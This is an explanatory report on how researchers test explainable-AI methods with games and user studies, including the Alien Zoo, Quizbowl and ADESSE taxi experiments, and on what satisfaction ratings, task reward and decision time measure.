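*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainable AI and found that 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined any goal that an explanation should achieve. Without a clear goal, even a well-run experiment may measure the wrong thing. But a goal can be clear enough to test without being formal. For example, a lender can ask refused applicants what they would have to change to get the loan, and count how many answer correctly.

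## How is a game turned into a test of explanations?

Players in a game have a goal and usually a score, so it is clear what an explanation should help them do. Researchers show explanations to some players and not to others, then compare how well the groups play or how well they predict what an AI player will do.

### Why researchers use games

With a known score, researchers don't have to argue about what counts as a good decision. Two radiologists may disagree about the right diagnosis, but nobody disputes that a player finished with 40 points. Players also make many decisions in a few minutes, which shows whether they improve, and the software can log every choice and how long it took. (Twelve decisions by one person are weaker evidence than one decision each by twelve people, since a good player tends to do well every time, and the statistical analysis has to allow for this.)

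The rules can also be new to everyone. An experiment about loans might include a former bank clerk and someone who has never borrowed money. If the researchers invent the rules, both start with the same knowledge.

Games can also attract many participants. In *From Players to Participants*, Salouhou, Dubourg and colleagues (2026) review video games in research on the mind and list large, diverse samples and rich data on behaviour among the benefits. They write that such games are still rare, partly because it is hard to make one that is both scientifically rigorous and worth playing. Most games in research on explanations are much simpler, with a few screens in a web browser.

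### Four roles for the participant

In some games, the participant *takes advice*, deciding whether to follow a move the AI suggests, as in a taxi game described in a later section. Another example is Quizbowl, a trivia game in which a question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players interrupt, or "buzz", when they think they know the answer, gaining 10 points if they are right and losing 5 if they are wrong. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) gave players a computer teammate that displayed its guesses and the reasons for them, but only the human could buzz.

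A participant can also *learn from explanations* to play better later. The chess experiment in the previous section worked this way, and so does the Alien Zoo, described below.

When the participant *plays beside an agent*, the two have to coordinate, as in experiments with Overcooked and Minecraft. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) illustrates this with a small grid world where an AI-controlled soldier protects a human-controlled farmer from skeletons. If the soldier explains that it is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south, the farmer can move closer to the soldier and keep farming. Researchers could compare the final scores or count how often the two get in each other's way.

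Finally, the participant can *watch an agent and predict it*, which is a form of forward simulation. In the same grid world, participants might say whether the soldier will go north or attack, or whether its overall goal is to protect the farmer or only to kill skeletons. The explanation can't mention the agent's next action because, as Gyevnar and Towers point out, that would give away the answer.

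An explanation that works in one role may fail in another. Someone predicting what an agent will do can study a long explanation, while a teammate in a fast game may have only a second or two.

### Designing the experiment

Researchers first decide what the explanation adds to the screen, and ideally they keep the screens otherwise identical for all groups. Extra text takes time to read and can distract people from the game. In the Quizbowl study, highlights appeared in the question itself, but the supporting evidence was in a panel below, so players had to look away from the clues to read it. If highlights help more than evidence in such a layout, the reason may be their position rather than their content. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that players may have paid less attention to some displays than to others.

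Researchers next choose a comparison group. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a condition without explanations, partly to check whether people could have guessed the answers anyway. In the Quizbowl study, that condition also hid the computer's guesses. The questions on which players saw only the guesses and their scores are therefore closer to an AI-only condition.

If each person plays both with and without explanations, practice can improve their results in the second half. *Counterbalancing* solves this by having half the participants start with explanations and the rest start without them. It works less well when people are supposed to learn from the explanations, because those who see them first still remember what they learned when they play without them. Separate groups usually work better for such studies.

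Feng and Boyd-Graber mixed the conditions more finely, choosing a combination of displays at random for each question. Their three displays (guesses, evidence and highlights) could each be on or off, which gave eight combinations. The target was for each player to see each combination on 20 of the 160 questions, so the software weighted each combination by 20 minus the number of times the player had already seen it. If a player had seen one combination 5 times and another 15 times, the first was three times as likely to come next.

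Practice rounds let people get used to the controls before their results count. The Quizbowl players had a tutorial but no warm-up questions, and Feng and Boyd-Graber planned to add them in future studies because the changing displays might have confused people.

Comprehension checks test whether people have understood the rules. Before the taxi game in *ADESSE* (2024), participants had to say which coloured square was the taxi, how far it could move and whether the goal was to maximise or minimise the reward. Someone who gets the last question wrong might pursue the wrong goal, however well they play. Attention checks during the game are meant to catch people who have stopped trying.

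Paying people according to their score gives them a reason to try, but the scoring rules affect how they play. Quizbowl gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 5 for a wrong one, so a player who has to answer immediately gains on average whenever the chance of being right is above one in three. With a larger penalty, players should reject more of the computer's guesses. If there are several goals, researchers also need to say which comes first. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second.

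The last choice is the number of rounds. People need enough rounds to learn from the explanations, but too many make them tired or bored. If people choose when to stop, the most enthusiastic players contribute more of the data. In the Quizbowl study, most novices stopped after the required 20 questions, but seven experts answered all 160 and so supplied a large share of the expert data.

### The Alien Zoo

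Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, designed a game to test whether people learn from counterfactual explanations. The player looks after a pack of aliens called shubs and has to find out what to feed them. A meal can contain up to six leaves from each of five plants, which makes 16,807 possible meals. The pack starts with 20 shubs. Each meal adds or removes up to ten, though the pack never falls below two.

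The model behind the game is a decision tree, which makes predictions through a series of if-then questions. Kuhl and colleagues trained it on artificial data that followed a hidden rule. In Experiment 1, the pack did better with more leaves of plant 2, up to five, but only if the meal also had one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. About 12% of all possible meals meet both conditions. Experiment 2 dropped the condition on plant 5, which raised the share to about 29%. In both experiments, the pattern did not hold for a sixth leaf of plant 2, so players could not win by always choosing the maximum.

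Players chose 12 meals. After every second meal, a screen showed the last two choices and how the pack had changed. The control group saw nothing more. For each meal, the other group also saw a counterfactual, a similar meal that would have led to a better result. For example, a player in Experiment 2 who had served four leaves of plant 2 and three of plant 4 might see the same meal with only two leaves of plant 4. If a meal was already about as good as possible, the player saw a message saying so instead. The button to continue appeared only after ten seconds, to stop people from skipping the feedback.

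Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people for each experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to the two groups. Participants received $3, and the five best players in each experiment got another $1. Twice during the game, participants had to type in the current number of shubs. The team excluded anyone who failed both checks, kept serving the same meal without improving, or gave only positive or only negative answers in the survey. That left 39 people in Experiment 1 and 43 in Experiment 2. Excluding people who did not improve could distort the results, but the team had fixed these criteria in advance.

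Players who received counterfactuals performed much better than control players. In Experiment 1, all 19 control players ended with two shubs, the minimum, while the average pack in the counterfactual group grew. The difference was statistically significant from round 9 onwards. With the simpler rule of Experiment 2, some control players also increased their pack, but the counterfactual group was significantly ahead from round 5. Decision times did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment.

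After the game, players ticked the plants they thought had mattered and, in a separate question, those that had not. They also rated their feedback from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages.

| | Exp. 1: control | Exp. 1: counterfactuals | Exp. 2: control | Exp. 2: counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants sorted correctly when asked which mattered (out of 5) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Plants sorted correctly when asked which did not matter (out of 5) | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
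| "Feedback helped me increase the pack" | 1.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| "I was able to use the feedback" | 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

All the differences in Experiment 1 were significant, but in Experiment 2 only the difference in ratings was. So the counterfactual group in Experiment 2 played much better but was not clearly better at naming the plants that mattered. However, everyone in that group recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57% of the control group, a difference the totals don't show.

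One possible reason for the mismatch is that a counterfactual contains a better meal, which a player can copy without working out the rule. Adding a group that sees randomly chosen meals and their results would show how much of the benefit comes simply from having more information about the game.

The ratings are also hard to compare because control players were rating a list of their own past meal choices and, in Experiment 1, had just lost nearly all their aliens.

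A larger study repeated the result for performance but not the one for ratings. *For Better or Worse* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) recruited 161 people, about 40 per group, a sample size calculated from the earlier data. The groups saw a better meal, a worse meal, one of each, or no counterfactual, and people were assigned to them in a fixed order rather than at random. People who saw better meals were significantly ahead of the control group from round 4, while those who saw only worse meals did not differ significantly from it. No two groups differed significantly in a combined score for how clear and usable people found their feedback.

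Kuhl and colleagues suggest that better meals helped most because they fit the player's aim of improving. Copying would also explain the pattern, since players gain nothing by copying a worse meal.

### When "plausible" counterfactuals helped less

The usual way to compute a counterfactual, which Wachter and colleagues proposed, is to search for the input *x′* that minimises

error(*x′*) + *C* × distance(*x′*, *x*)

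Here *x* is the original input, such as the player's meal. The error is small if the model's output for *x′* is close to the desired one, and *C* controls how heavily the search penalises changes to the original. The result is the *closest* counterfactual, but it may combine input values that never occur together in reality. To avoid this, some methods only accept *plausible* counterfactuals, for instance by choosing them from the model's training data.

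Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared closest and plausible counterfactuals in the Alien Zoo. They expected plausible counterfactuals to help more, because repeatedly seeing typical cases might teach people how the data worked. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 74, of whom 40 had seen closest counterfactuals and 34 plausible ones.

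The closest group did better, with significantly larger packs in rounds 11 and 12. With only ten rounds, the study would have found no significant difference. The groups did not differ significantly in decision time, in how well they identified the plants that mattered, or in how useful they found the feedback.

The result is less reliable than it looks. This version of the game multiplied the pack by a number between 0 and 2 after every meal, so a pack of 10 could in theory reach about 41,000 by the end. A few very successful players could have produced much of the late gap. The team switched to adding and subtracting shubs for this reason in their experiments with a control group, which ran a few months later. They also excluded more people from the plausible group (16) than from the closest group (10).

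If the effect is real, the setting may explain it. Kuhl and colleagues point out that a novice does not know which meals are normal for an alien, so a "plausible" meal seems no more plausible than any other. Closest counterfactuals at least resemble what the player has just tried. But a loan applicant knows what is normal, and would have little use for a counterfactual in which she is five years younger, however small that change is mathematically. Players in the Alien Zoo can change any plant, so they never receive impossible advice.

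### Do the results apply to doctors and operators?

The Alien Zoo's players were novices who could win an extra dollar or two. Doctors and power-plant operators have years of training and far more to lose, so the results may not carry over to them. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that seeing worse meals might have motivated players more if they had stood to lose something from their mistakes.

The Quizbowl study provides some evidence for this objection. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 enthusiasts and 40 novices and analysed 30 of each. Highlights improved the experts' accuracy most, while evidence helped the novices most, so a study of novices alone would have led to the wrong choice of display for experts. The novices also became too trusting. They buzzed much later than the experts without help but at about the same point with explanations, although they were still less accurate. Expertise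 may not be the only cause of these differences, because the experts competed against each other while each novice played without opponents.

The main argument for abstract games is that participants can't rely on prior knowledge. Suppose participants see a feature attribution for a loan decision and correctly predict that the model will refuse someone with large debts. They may have understood the explanation, or they may just know how lenders think. A game avoids this problem because nobody knows in advance what shubs eat. For the same reason, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) had people check recommendations of recipes and medicines for aliens. Each question involved a different alien, to discourage people from applying what they had learned from the previous one.

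This defence is good when a study tests whether people can extract information from an explanation, but weaker when it tests whether an explanation helps a doctor catch the AI's mistakes. A doctor needs medical knowledge to notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, and a game that removes such knowledge cannot test whether she would notice. Gyevnar and Towers similarly call simple grid worlds a necessary first step towards studies in settings closer to real use.

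Some studies use games that people already play well, such as quizbowl and chess. Skilled players can use their expertise to question the AI, and they are easier to recruit than radiologists. Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited their 40 experts by advertising on an online forum.

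## What do satisfaction ratings, task reward and decision time measure?

Satisfaction ratings measure what people think of an explanation. Task reward is the score people earn, which measures how well they do the task when they have the explanation. Decision time is how long they take to decide. None of these measures understanding directly, and one can improve while another gets worse.

### The explanation satisfaction scale

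The best-known questionnaire comes from Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. After working with it, people rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). In slightly shortened form, the statements are:

1. From the explanation, I understand how the system works.
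2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Someone who answers 4 to six of these and 3 to the other two scores 30 out of 40, or 3.75 on average.

Hoffman and colleagues drew the statements from psychological research on explanation. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped a ninth statement, about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. It was also the only statement where agreement meant dissatisfaction, so a participant who agrees with everything out of politeness now gets the highest satisfaction score.

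People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.86 out of 1). But people would also answer consistently if they just liked the system in general.

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, with a p-value just under 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first average is also puzzling, since the scale has eight statements rated up to 5, for a maximum of 40. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, which seems stronger than these results support. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the scale as widely used but not psychometrically validated. *Explaining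 AI Without Code* (2026) still gave its participants a lightly reworded version.

### Opinion and usefulness

Gyevnar and Towers object that ratings measure what users think of an explanation, not whether it helps them do anything. They add that answers may depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. In their view, researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, without testing whether it serves its purpose. Hoffman and colleagues did not intend the scale to be used that way. They proposed separate measures of understanding, trust and performance, and only hypothesized that satisfying explanations lead to better understanding.

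Later experiments give that hypothesis little support. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should claim their state pension to get the most money over their lifetimes. During practice, the program showed everyone the best ages. One group saw only those ages. A second also got placebo explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". A third instead got reasons they could reuse, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments.

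In a test without help, people who had seen the useful explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had seen placebos and 2.9 for those who had seen no explanation. Only the difference from the placebo group was significant, although people given useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than either other group. Satisfaction with the AI assistant was practically the same in the placebo and useful groups, but the satisfaction score was crude, since one of its three statements was "I enjoyed the AI agent."

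Participants also rated how well the practice had prepared them for the test, and this rating did correlate with performance. Higher ratings went with lower error, with a correlation of −0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. But participants gave this rating after seeing their errors and bonuses, so they may just have been reporting how the test went.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people used heatmaps to predict an AI's outputs. Their ratings of five statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' scale correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with the accuracy of their predictions (0.24 at most). Among people who saw the least correct heatmaps, accuracy was 52.5%, barely better than guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Among those who saw fully correct heatmaps, the correlations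 with accuracy were somewhat stronger (0.28 to 0.43). In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found no correlation between self-rated understanding and accuracy in the game Ms. Pacman.

Ratings are still worth collecting. People may not use a system whose explanations they dislike, and Gyevnar and Towers recommend ratings partly to study adoption. Comparing ratings with performance can also reveal false confidence, as with the 37% above. Designers can use answers to single statements to find what to fix. For example, fewer than 35% of people found even the fully correct heatmaps complete.

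### Measures based on behaviour

Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure behaviour as well, and to choose the measure to suit the explanation's purpose. They consider two purposes: finding faults in an agent and working alongside one.

| Purpose | Measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Predicting the agent's next action | May be easy to guess, and reveals little about long plans |
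| Finding faults | Picking the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| Finding faults | Predicting what it wants to achieve in the next few moves | Nobody has an agreed definition of such a sub-goal |
| Finding faults | Saying what change in the situation would make it act differently | The smallest such change is expensive to compute |
| Working together | Score in the task | People can score well without an explanation |
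| Working together | How often human and agent get in each other's way | Hard to measure |
| Both | Time taken | Very noisy |

Asking what change would make the agent act differently is a poor test of counterfactual explanations, which usually state that change.

### How much of the reward comes from the explanation?

Good advice can raise a score by itself, so only a comparison with the AI-only condition shows what the explanation added.

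In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that separates the two effects. They showed 102 people photographs of 24 meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. Some participants got advice from a simulated AI designed to be right about 75% of the time.

| Group | People | Correct answers |
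|---|---|---|
| No AI | 18 | 46% |
| Advice only | 19 | 68% |
| Advice with explanations | 65 | 74% |

The advice alone came with 22 of the 28 points between the first group and the last. The other 6 points were statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the calculation appears to have treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Buçinca and colleagues report repeating the experiment and getting the same main results. Even with explanations, people did no better than they would have by copying the AI every time.

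An average score can also hide a difference in how well people do when the AI is wrong. Everyone in the explanation group saw two styles of explanation, for 12 meals each. One showed four meals that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two styles, but when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, the figures were 78% and 81%.

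People missed more of the AI's errors with ingredient lists than with the other style. But when asked to compare the two, 65% said they trusted the AI with ingredient lists more, 68% found it more helpful and 63% preferred it. A lender that chose a style by asking its loan officers which they preferred could therefore end up with more uncorrected mistakes.

### Predicting the AI is a different task from deciding with it

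Buçinca and colleagues also ran an experiment on forward simulation, which they call a proxy task because it stands in for real decisions. They told 183 people the true fat content of each meal and asked them to predict the AI's decision from its explanation. Accuracy was 64% with both styles of explanation, and it did not differ significantly between them when the explanations contained errors either. So this experiment did not suggest that one style would help people catch more of the AI's mistakes.

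Preferences were reversed. In the prediction task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals, and 58% trusted it more.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this happened because people have to study the AI's explanation to predict its decision, but can skip it when making their own. Participants in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding. People making real decisions may have avoided that effort by accepting the advice, and may even have taken a demanding explanation as a sign of competence.

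A follow-up study fits this account. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. But the sample was small and mostly graduate students, and the experiments did not measure attention directly.

The result means that success at predicting an agent is weak evidence about joint decisions. Forward simulation is still useful for finding faults in an agent, because that requires predicting it. More recent research often combines ratings with behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance through behaviour, and 20 of them also collected ratings.

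### Why a shorter decision time can be good or bad

Decision time is the easiest of the three measures to record but probably the hardest to interpret, because it includes time spent reading the explanation, thinking about the decision, and being confused or distracted. People who answer quickly may have found the explanation clear, or they may not have read it. Gyevnar and Towers accept time as a rough indicator of mental effort and consider faster teams better if they perform equally well.

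A further problem arises when participants give up, as a study of PolicyExplainer shows. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) introduces this program, which lets people click on a chart to ask why an agent took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a given action. The study compared the program's visual answers with text answers that listed every relevant condition. Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning used both versions and told the researchers when they thought they had understood each answer.

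| Question | Visual answers | Text answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Why not? | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When? | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

The visual answers seem to have saved a lot of time on the first two questions and none on the third. But participants gave up on many of the text answers because they found them too long and difficult, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the averages.

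For example, suppose five text answers would take 40, 50, 60, 120 and 180 seconds to understand, an average of 90. If people abandon the two hardest and the researcher averages only the rest, the result is 50 seconds. Leaving out the hardest answers makes the text look much quicker to understand than it was. This may explain the near tie on "When?", so the tie is not good evidence that the two versions were equally quick. A fairer comparison would also report how many answers people abandoned, or count how many they understood within a fixed time.

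Even the completed trials measured only how long participants took to feel that they had understood, because nobody tested their understanding. All ten participants rated the visual answers 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand, but these ratings are also opinions. When using PolicyExplainer, participants could consult its other panels, so the two versions differed in more than the form of the answer.

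### What people give up when they hurry

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) measured time together with accuracy and overreliance. In the main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine earned 1 point, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, and people could check that symptom against the rules.

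Some participants saw the advice and explanation right away, while others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing them. Half the participants had a 60-second timer for each alien. It turned red when time ran out, but they could still answer.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Inferior or wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no clock | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No AI, clock | 0.51 | 44 | – |
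| AI at once, no clock | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| AI at once, clock | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| AI after own answer, no clock | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| AI after own answer, clock | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Measured by score and time alone, people who saw the AI's advice at once coped very well with time pressure, almost halving their time while losing only 0.03 points per alien. But they also followed inferior or wrong advice much more often, which suggests that they saved time partly by checking less. This barely lowered their score because such advice came up for only 40% of the aliens, and half of it still earned half a point. The same habit would do more harm with an AI that was less accurate or whose errors were more serious.

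Swaroop and colleagues always showed the advice and the explanation together, so their results can't be used to work out how much time the explanation added or saved. In an earlier experiment of theirs, with 159 people, participants who had worked under time pressure kept up their fast pace after it was removed. The order of the conditions therefore affected the times, which is a risk in within-subject designs.

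### A result with mixed measures

Suppose 120 people play an invented game with an AI adviser. Half of them, chosen at random, see only the advice, and the other half also see an explanation.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.9 | +0.8 (0.5 to 1.1) |
| Reward (out of 100) | 70 | 70 | 0 (−4 to 4) |
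| Seconds per decision | 20 | 28 | +8 (5 to 11) |

The researcher may conclude that players preferred the version with the explanation and took about 8 seconds longer over each decision when using it. The explanation did not detectably change their reward, and the data fit poorly with a gain or loss of much more than 4 points. If the job involves a queue of cases, the extra time is a considerable drawback, because people would make about 29% fewer decisions an hour.

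The higher satisfaction is not evidence that players understood the AI better, and they could have spent the extra 8 seconds either checking carefully or puzzling over a confusing text. The explanation might also have changed their decisions without changing the reward, if they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice and the two effects cancelled out. The researcher could check this by analysing good and bad advice separately, and could add rounds without the AI to find out whether players had learned anything from the explanations.

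## What did the taxi-driver game show about explaining an agent's advice?

People playing a taxi game were more satisfied with one kind of explanation than with another, and took about 27% less time per move with it. They also earned more, but that difference could plausibly be due to chance. Everyone saw an explanation at every step, so we can't tell from this study whether either kind is better than advice alone.

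The game comes from *ADESSE*, in which Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues present an explanation method of the same name. They criticise earlier explainable AI research for its lack of user studies. In their own user study, they recorded satisfaction, reward and decision time.

### The adviser

The city is a 20-by-20 grid of cells, and each step stands for ten minutes. The taxi can stay where it is or move up to two cells in any direction. Dropping off a passenger earns 10 points, and each step without a passenger costs 1. Players therefore have to guess where the next passengers will be, and an AI adviser suggests a cell to go to.

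The adviser has two components. One is a neural network that predicts how many people in each cell will request a taxi in the next step. Its 20 inputs include the number of requests in that cell now and 10, 20 and 30 minutes ago, nearby points of interest, the time, the weather and whether it is a public holiday. Schleibaum and colleagues trained and checked it on 186 million New York taxi trips from 2015 and 2016. Its predictions were off by 1.26 trips per cell on average. (The records cover only trips that took place, so people who gave up waiting for a taxi are missing.)

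The other component is a policy that turns these predictions into advice. It uses the predicted requests and the available taxis in every cell to estimate a *Q-value* for each possible move, which is the total reward the taxi can expect if it makes that move now and the best moves afterwards. The adviser recommends the move with the highest Q-value. If there is a busy area just beyond an empty cell, it may recommend driving to the empty cell, even though the taxi loses a point.

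On the player's screen, a yellow square marks the taxi and a blue square marks the recommended cell. Players can go there or choose another move.

### What the explanation contains

Many explanation methods treat an AI system as a single black box. ADESSE explains its agent's two components separately and combines the results in one display with a short list, a heatmap and a set of arrows.

The map labels the taxi's current cell A, the recommended cell B, and the next few cells on the planned route C to F. When the player selects one of these cells, a list shows the inputs that contributed most to the demand prediction there, such as the current number of requests or the hour. ADESSE ranks the inputs with SHAP, the feature-attribution method described at the start of this report.

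The heatmap summarises what the policy takes into account. Instead of one map for requests and another for taxis, ADESSE gives each cell a single score, the *demand-supply index*:

index = 0.75 × (requests in the cell ÷ taxis in the cell) + 0.25 × (requests in the cell ÷ average requests per cell)

The requests are the predicted ones. If the cell has no available taxis, the index is 0.

Suppose the network predicts 800 requests across the 400 cells, an average of 2 per cell. A cell with 6 predicted requests and 3 available taxis scores 0.75 × 6/3 + 0.25 × 6/2 = 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. If 12 taxis were available there, it would score 1.125, because more drivers would share the same passengers.

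With six passengers and one taxi, the same cell would score 5.25. With no taxis, it scores 0 and turns the darkest red on the map, like a cell where nobody wants a ride, even though six passengers and no competition seems ideal for a driver. Giving cells without taxis a score of 0 avoids dividing by zero, but it could steer players who rely on the colours away from good cells.

The policy doesn't use the index. Schleibaum and colleagues designed the formula and chose the 0.75 weight, so the heatmap gives a sensible summary of the policy's inputs but doesn't show how the policy weighs them. An arrow could point into a dark red cell even when the policy is working correctly.

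Each new task also needs its own index. In a second environment, an aircraft fights a forest fire, and each cell has a fuel level and a fire risk between 0 and 1. A burning cell scores −(fuel × fire risk), and any other cell scores (1 − fuel) × (1 − fire risk). For example, a burning cell with fuel of 0.8 and a risk of 0.5 scores −0.4. Schleibaum and colleagues generated explanations for this environment but did not test them on people.

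The arrows show the policy. For every cell on the map, ADESSE imagines the taxi there, leaves everything else unchanged, and draws the move that the policy would recommend. A darker arrow means that the choice of move matters more in that cell:

importance = highest Q-value − lowest Q-value

ADESSE then rescales the importance values so that the least important cell on the map gets 0 and the most important gets 1. For example, if the best move from a cell has a Q-value of 60 and the worst has 45, the cell's importance is 15. If importance ranges from 5 to 25 across the map, the cell gets (15 − 5) / (25 − 5) = 0.5, and its arrow is medium gray.

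This measure compares the best move with the worst, though players are more likely to hesitate between the best two. If the second-best move in the example had a Q-value of 59.5, a player would lose almost nothing by choosing it over the move the arrow recommends, but the arrow would be just as dark.

### The study

Schleibaum and colleagues recruited 28 adults with an average age of 29. Eighteen lived in Germany and six in Israel, and 22 had a university degree. Each person played two trials of twelve steps (two hours of taxi time), one with ADESSE and one with a baseline explanation. Half of them, chosen at random, played with ADESSE first.

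The baseline applied LIME to the adviser as a whole and showed five saliency maps at every step, each for a different input. One map, for example, showed how the current requests in each cell had influenced the advice. Schleibaum and colleagues had considered SHAP, but it usually took more than two minutes per explanation when applied to the whole adviser.

After each trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 5. The statements came from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, with some rewording and without the one about usefulness for one's goals. Participants rated ADESSE higher on all seven, including how well it helped them understand the advice, how complete it was and whether it showed how trustworthy the agent was. Every difference had a p-value of 0.01 or less.

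The table shows the other results. The confidence intervals and effect sizes follow from the published averages and test statistics.

| | Time per action | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average with ADESSE (standard deviation) | 38.78 (15.90) | 98.18 (13.18) |
| Average with LIME (standard deviation) | 52.82 (27.72) | 90.18 (18.13) |
| Difference (95% confidence interval) | −14.0 (−23.9 to −4.2) | +8.0 (−1.0 to 17.0) |
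| *t* | 2.92 | 1.82 |
| p-value | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Paired effect size | 0.55 | 0.34 |

*ADESSE* gives no unit for the times, but they are almost certainly seconds, since even the faster trial would have lasted nearly eight hours if they were minutes. If so, twelve actions took about 8 minutes with ADESSE and 11 with LIME.

The most obvious reason for the time saved is that people had less to look at, as Schleibaum and colleagues suggest. By their measure of size, the LIME explanation was more than three times as large as ADESSE's. People may also have spent less time waiting. In a separate speed test on a grid of this size, LIME took 10 seconds to produce an explanation and ADESSE took 1.3. If the game computed explanations while the clock was running, this difference could account for almost 9 of the 14 seconds saved.

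### Did players earn more?

According to the abstract of *ADESSE*, players who saw its explanations were "significantly more satisfied", earned a higher reward and chose their moves faster. All of this is true of the 28 players, but the difference in reward was not statistically significant, though readers of the abstract will probably assume it was. Its p-value was 0.0796, above the threshold of 0.05 that Schleibaum and colleagues had set. They report this in the results section, where they conclude that the data "partially supports" their prediction of a higher reward.

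"Partially" is a doubtful word for a result like this. *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* (2025) criticises the similar habit of calling a p-value just above the threshold a "trend". People who treat 0.06 as pointing towards significance don't treat 0.04 as pointing away from it, though the same reasoning applies. They also assume that more participants would have made the result significant, but more data could just as well have shrunk the difference.

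However, Schleibaum and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect, and a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, would have given a p-value of about 0.04. If they had committed to that test in advance, they could have called the same result significant. This mostly shows that little should depend on whether a result falls above or below 0.05.

The average gain of 8 points is worth less than one extra passenger in twelve steps. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 17, so the data are about as consistent with a useful improvement as with almost none.

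### How many players would it take?

To plan a larger study, a researcher needs an effect size that suits the design. When each person plays under both conditions, the relevant one is the average difference divided by the spread of the individual *differences*. As Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains, it can be calculated from the *t* statistic and the number of people *n*:

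paired effect size = *t* / √*n*

With 28 people, √*n* is 5.29. The effect size is therefore 2.92 / 5.29 = 0.55 for time and 1.82 / 5.29 = 0.34 for reward.

The usual target is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and has the assumed size. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, a good approximation is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)² + 2

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power target. For reward, where the effect is 0.34, this gives (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.34² + 2, or about 70 people. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) gives a consistent figure of 52 people for a slightly larger effect of 0.4.

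With 28 people, the study had 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.55, the size of the effect on time. If the true effect on reward were 0.34, a study of this size would detect it only about 42% of the time.

Seventy people is still only a rough estimate. Lakens warns that effect sizes from single experiments are often very imprecise, and so are the sample sizes calculated from them. Brysbaert considers small pilot studies almost worthless for this purpose. If the true effect were 0.2, which the data don't rule out, the same formula would give a sample size of about 200.

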